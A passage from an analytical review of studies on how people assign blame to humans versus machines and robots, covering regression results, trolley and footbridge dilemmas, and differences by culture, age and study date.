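| Harm | 0.143 | −0.218 | −0.134 |
| Unfairness | 0.275* | −0.016 | −0.539* |
| Betrayal | −0.029 | −0.453* | −0.412* |
| Subversion | −0.022 | −0.376 | −0.384* |
| Degradation | −0.070 | −0.604* | −0.484* |
| Oppression | −0.009 | −0.549* | −0.607* |

According to the paper's abstract, people base blame more on ability and intention when judging machines than when judging humans, for every kind of wrong except harm. For wrongs other than harm, this would be the reverse of the claimed shift toward judging machines by outcomes.

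The table supports the abstract's claim about intention only for unfairness. Across all six kinds, intention affects blame almost equally for humans and machines. By a rough calculation from the published averages, seeing an act as intentional added about 0.33 standard deviations of blame for a human and 0.39 for a machine.

The numbers for ability are negative, which seems to contradict the abstract, and according to the paper's results section, ability matters less for machines. But the numbers may have the wrong sign. In the regression without interactions, ability has a coefficient of 0.481 for humans and machines together, and a combined coefficient normally lies between the two separate ones. In the second regression, however, the coefficient is 0.286 for humans and, if the sign is right, even lower for machines, which would put both below 0.481. The sign could be wrong if the ability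 scale was accidentally reversed in the interaction term. In that case the abstract would be right about ability, and people would blame a machine more readily when they thought it could have acted differently.

Maninger and Shank conclude that direct harm is special because people judge a machine no more leniently than a human for it. None of the differences for harm is significant, but they are based on only 279 judgments, compared with 1,587 for all six kinds. The estimated difference in intention is also larger for harm than the average, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

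The study treats harm as a category, and nobody rated how harmful each act was. Two of the three harm stories describe insults, and the third describes jabbing a dog. The regression also uses wrongness to predict blame, so if intention makes an act seem more wrong, the regression attributes that part of intention's effect on blame to wrongness. The study therefore can't show how much weight harm has, or whether more agency would change that weight.

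Other studies disagree about whether people judge humans or machines more harshly, partly because some harms, such as insults, are normally deliberate and others, such as car crashes, normally aren't. People thought the insults and the jabbing were worse when a human was responsible, but they judged the machine more harshly in the book's car accidents. The book's equations predict the same reversal, with harsher judgments of machines for severe accidents and of humans for severe deliberate harm.

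For some wrongs, a machine's place in society probably matters more than its agency. When a person ignored or interrupted a superior, 18 percent of participants saw nothing wrong, compared with 39 percent when a machine did something similar to its user. A smart home system that turns up the television while its user is talking is annoying, but few people think it owes anybody respect, and making it better at planning might not change their view.

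### Sacrificial dilemmas

Chen and Xie took the runaway train story from *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), which reported two experiments with 316 people. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice one miner to save the others, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not doing so. They generally thought the sacrifice was permissible for a human too, but blamed a human who made it more than one who did nothing. People therefore seemed to care more about the number of deaths when a robot made the decision.

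A robot's appearance may change this pattern. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), ran three more studies and again found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. According to Maninger and Shank's summary, when a humanoid robot made the sacrifice, people blamed it more like they would blame a human. This resembles the shift Zhang and colleagues describe, in which people treat a machine more like a human when it seems more human. But a human-looking body doesn't prove that people saw more agency in the robot.

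Dilemmas like this test whether people care more about the number of deaths or about a rule against killing. They don't compare accidental with deliberate harm, because whoever diverts the train knows that a miner will die. Someone who cares less about the number of deaths may therefore care more about the rule but no more about intention.

Later studies found smaller differences between humans and machines. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 71.1 percent of participants thought it permissible for a human repairman to divert the train, and the same share thought it permissible for the robot. Slightly more thought the robot *should* do it than thought the human should (78.7 against 73.1 percent), but the difference wasn't significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 13 percentage points, so people may still expect the sacrifice from robots a little more often. Chen and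 Xie didn't ask about blame.

In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 626 students about two classic dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, a railway worker or an AI program can switch a runaway trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path.

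In the first experiment, which used only the trolley, students blamed the AI more than the human (44.0 against 31.6 out of 100), whether or not the actor switched the track. In the second, which used only the footbridge, blame didn't depend significantly on who the actor was. In the third, each student judged both dilemmas, and the overall difference in blame found in the first experiment disappeared. Wrongness ratings didn't differ significantly between humans and AIs in any of the three experiments.

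One comparison in the third experiment comes close to testing the weight of intention. In both the footbridge and trolley dilemmas, intervening kills one person and saves five. But in the footbridge dilemma the actor uses the victim's body to stop the trolley, while in the trolley dilemma the death is a side effect. The table shows how wrong students thought it was to intervene.

| Actor | Switching the track | Pushing someone | Difference |
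|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 54.0 | 65.4 | 11.3 |
| AI | 48.3 | 59.8 | 11.5 |

Killing someone as a means of saving the others made the act seem worse by almost exactly the same amount for the human and the AI. Pushing a person also requires physical force, so intention may not explain the whole increase. Still, if people ignored a machine's intentions and considered only who died, the increase should have been much smaller for the AI.

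Other evidence suggests the opposite. Chen and Xie describe research in which people held humans and robots to similar norms when the death was a side effect, but to different ones when the actor used the victim as a means. In the second case, more people thought a robot should sacrifice the victim than thought a human should. This would suggest that people give less weight to using someone as a means when a robot does it. The two results may differ because in one case people rated how wrong an act was after it had happened, and in the other they judged what the actor ought to do.

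People also care about whom a machine saves, not only how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people about a rescue. Participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim of an accident than of a robot that saved the two people who had caused it. Doing nothing was not an option in this rescue. In the runaway train story, however, a robot that lets more people die has also failed to act, so the extra blame could be for its passivity as much as for the deaths.

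### Who is asked, and when

The respondents who judged Alice were British, and those in the 2021 book and the fertilizer experiment were American. Nobody has given the same stories to people in several countries and compared how agency changes the weight they give to harm and intention.

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in Japan and the United States both blamed robots more for failing to intervene in moral dilemmas, although they differed somewhat in how far they treated robots as moral agents. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that people in the United States, Japan and Germany on average rated the moral responsibility of AI systems above the midpoint of the scale. These results make it less likely that blaming machines is peculiar to one country, but they don't show how people weigh harm against intention.

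Age may matter as well as nationality. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and found that how much moral agency people see in a machine depends on its appearance, how researchers present it, the respondent's age and culture, and the setting, such as a military operation. The students in the dilemma experiments were about 19 on average, while the average age in the main studies of machine intelligence was between 41 and 44. Comparing the two sets of results therefore mixes differences in age, country and the questions asked.

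Tok and colleagues conclude that people see machines as having "partial" moral agency. They note that few studies have measured perceived agency directly, because a suitable scale is fairly new, so they treat blame and similar judgments as signs of it. This is reasonable for a review of when people see machines as moral agents. But a study that infers perceived agency from blame can't test whether perceived agency affects blame, so not all 36 studies provide evidence about the shift.

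The date of a study may also matter. Zhang and colleagues published their results in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many respondents had probably never talked with a machine that could explain a plan, or used one that could carry it out. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher in both agency and experience after seeing its answers to just three prompts. Someone who now uses AI agents at work might find it hard to imagine a machine with as little agency as the simpler Alice was supposed to have. The two descriptions of Alice could then seem more alike, and the measured effect of agency would shrink even if people's moral reasoning hadn't changed.

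Ladak and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with AI didn't see significantly more moral agency in it. Each extra point of familiarity went with a rating of moral agency 0.9 points higher out of 100 (confidence interval about −0.4 to 2.2). So wider use of AI may not much change how responsible people think machines can be.

Newer data haven't settled this, because the machines in the stories have changed less than real machines have. Chen and Xie questioned people in August 2025 but used the "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" from the 2015 story. Myers and Everett used a fictional AI called OmegaAI. Ladak and colleagues asked about real products, including ChatGPT, but not about anything those products had done wrong. None of these studies asked people to compare an accident with a deliberate wrong by an AI agent they had used themselves.

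Written stories have another limitation, which newer machines wouldn't remove. A story can state that Jarvis knew about the pollution, but after a real accident people have to work out what a machine knew or was trying to do. Their assumptions may then affect their judgment more than the weight they give to its intentions. In the crash experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, people gave the self-driving car extra blame only until they had evidence about the crash.
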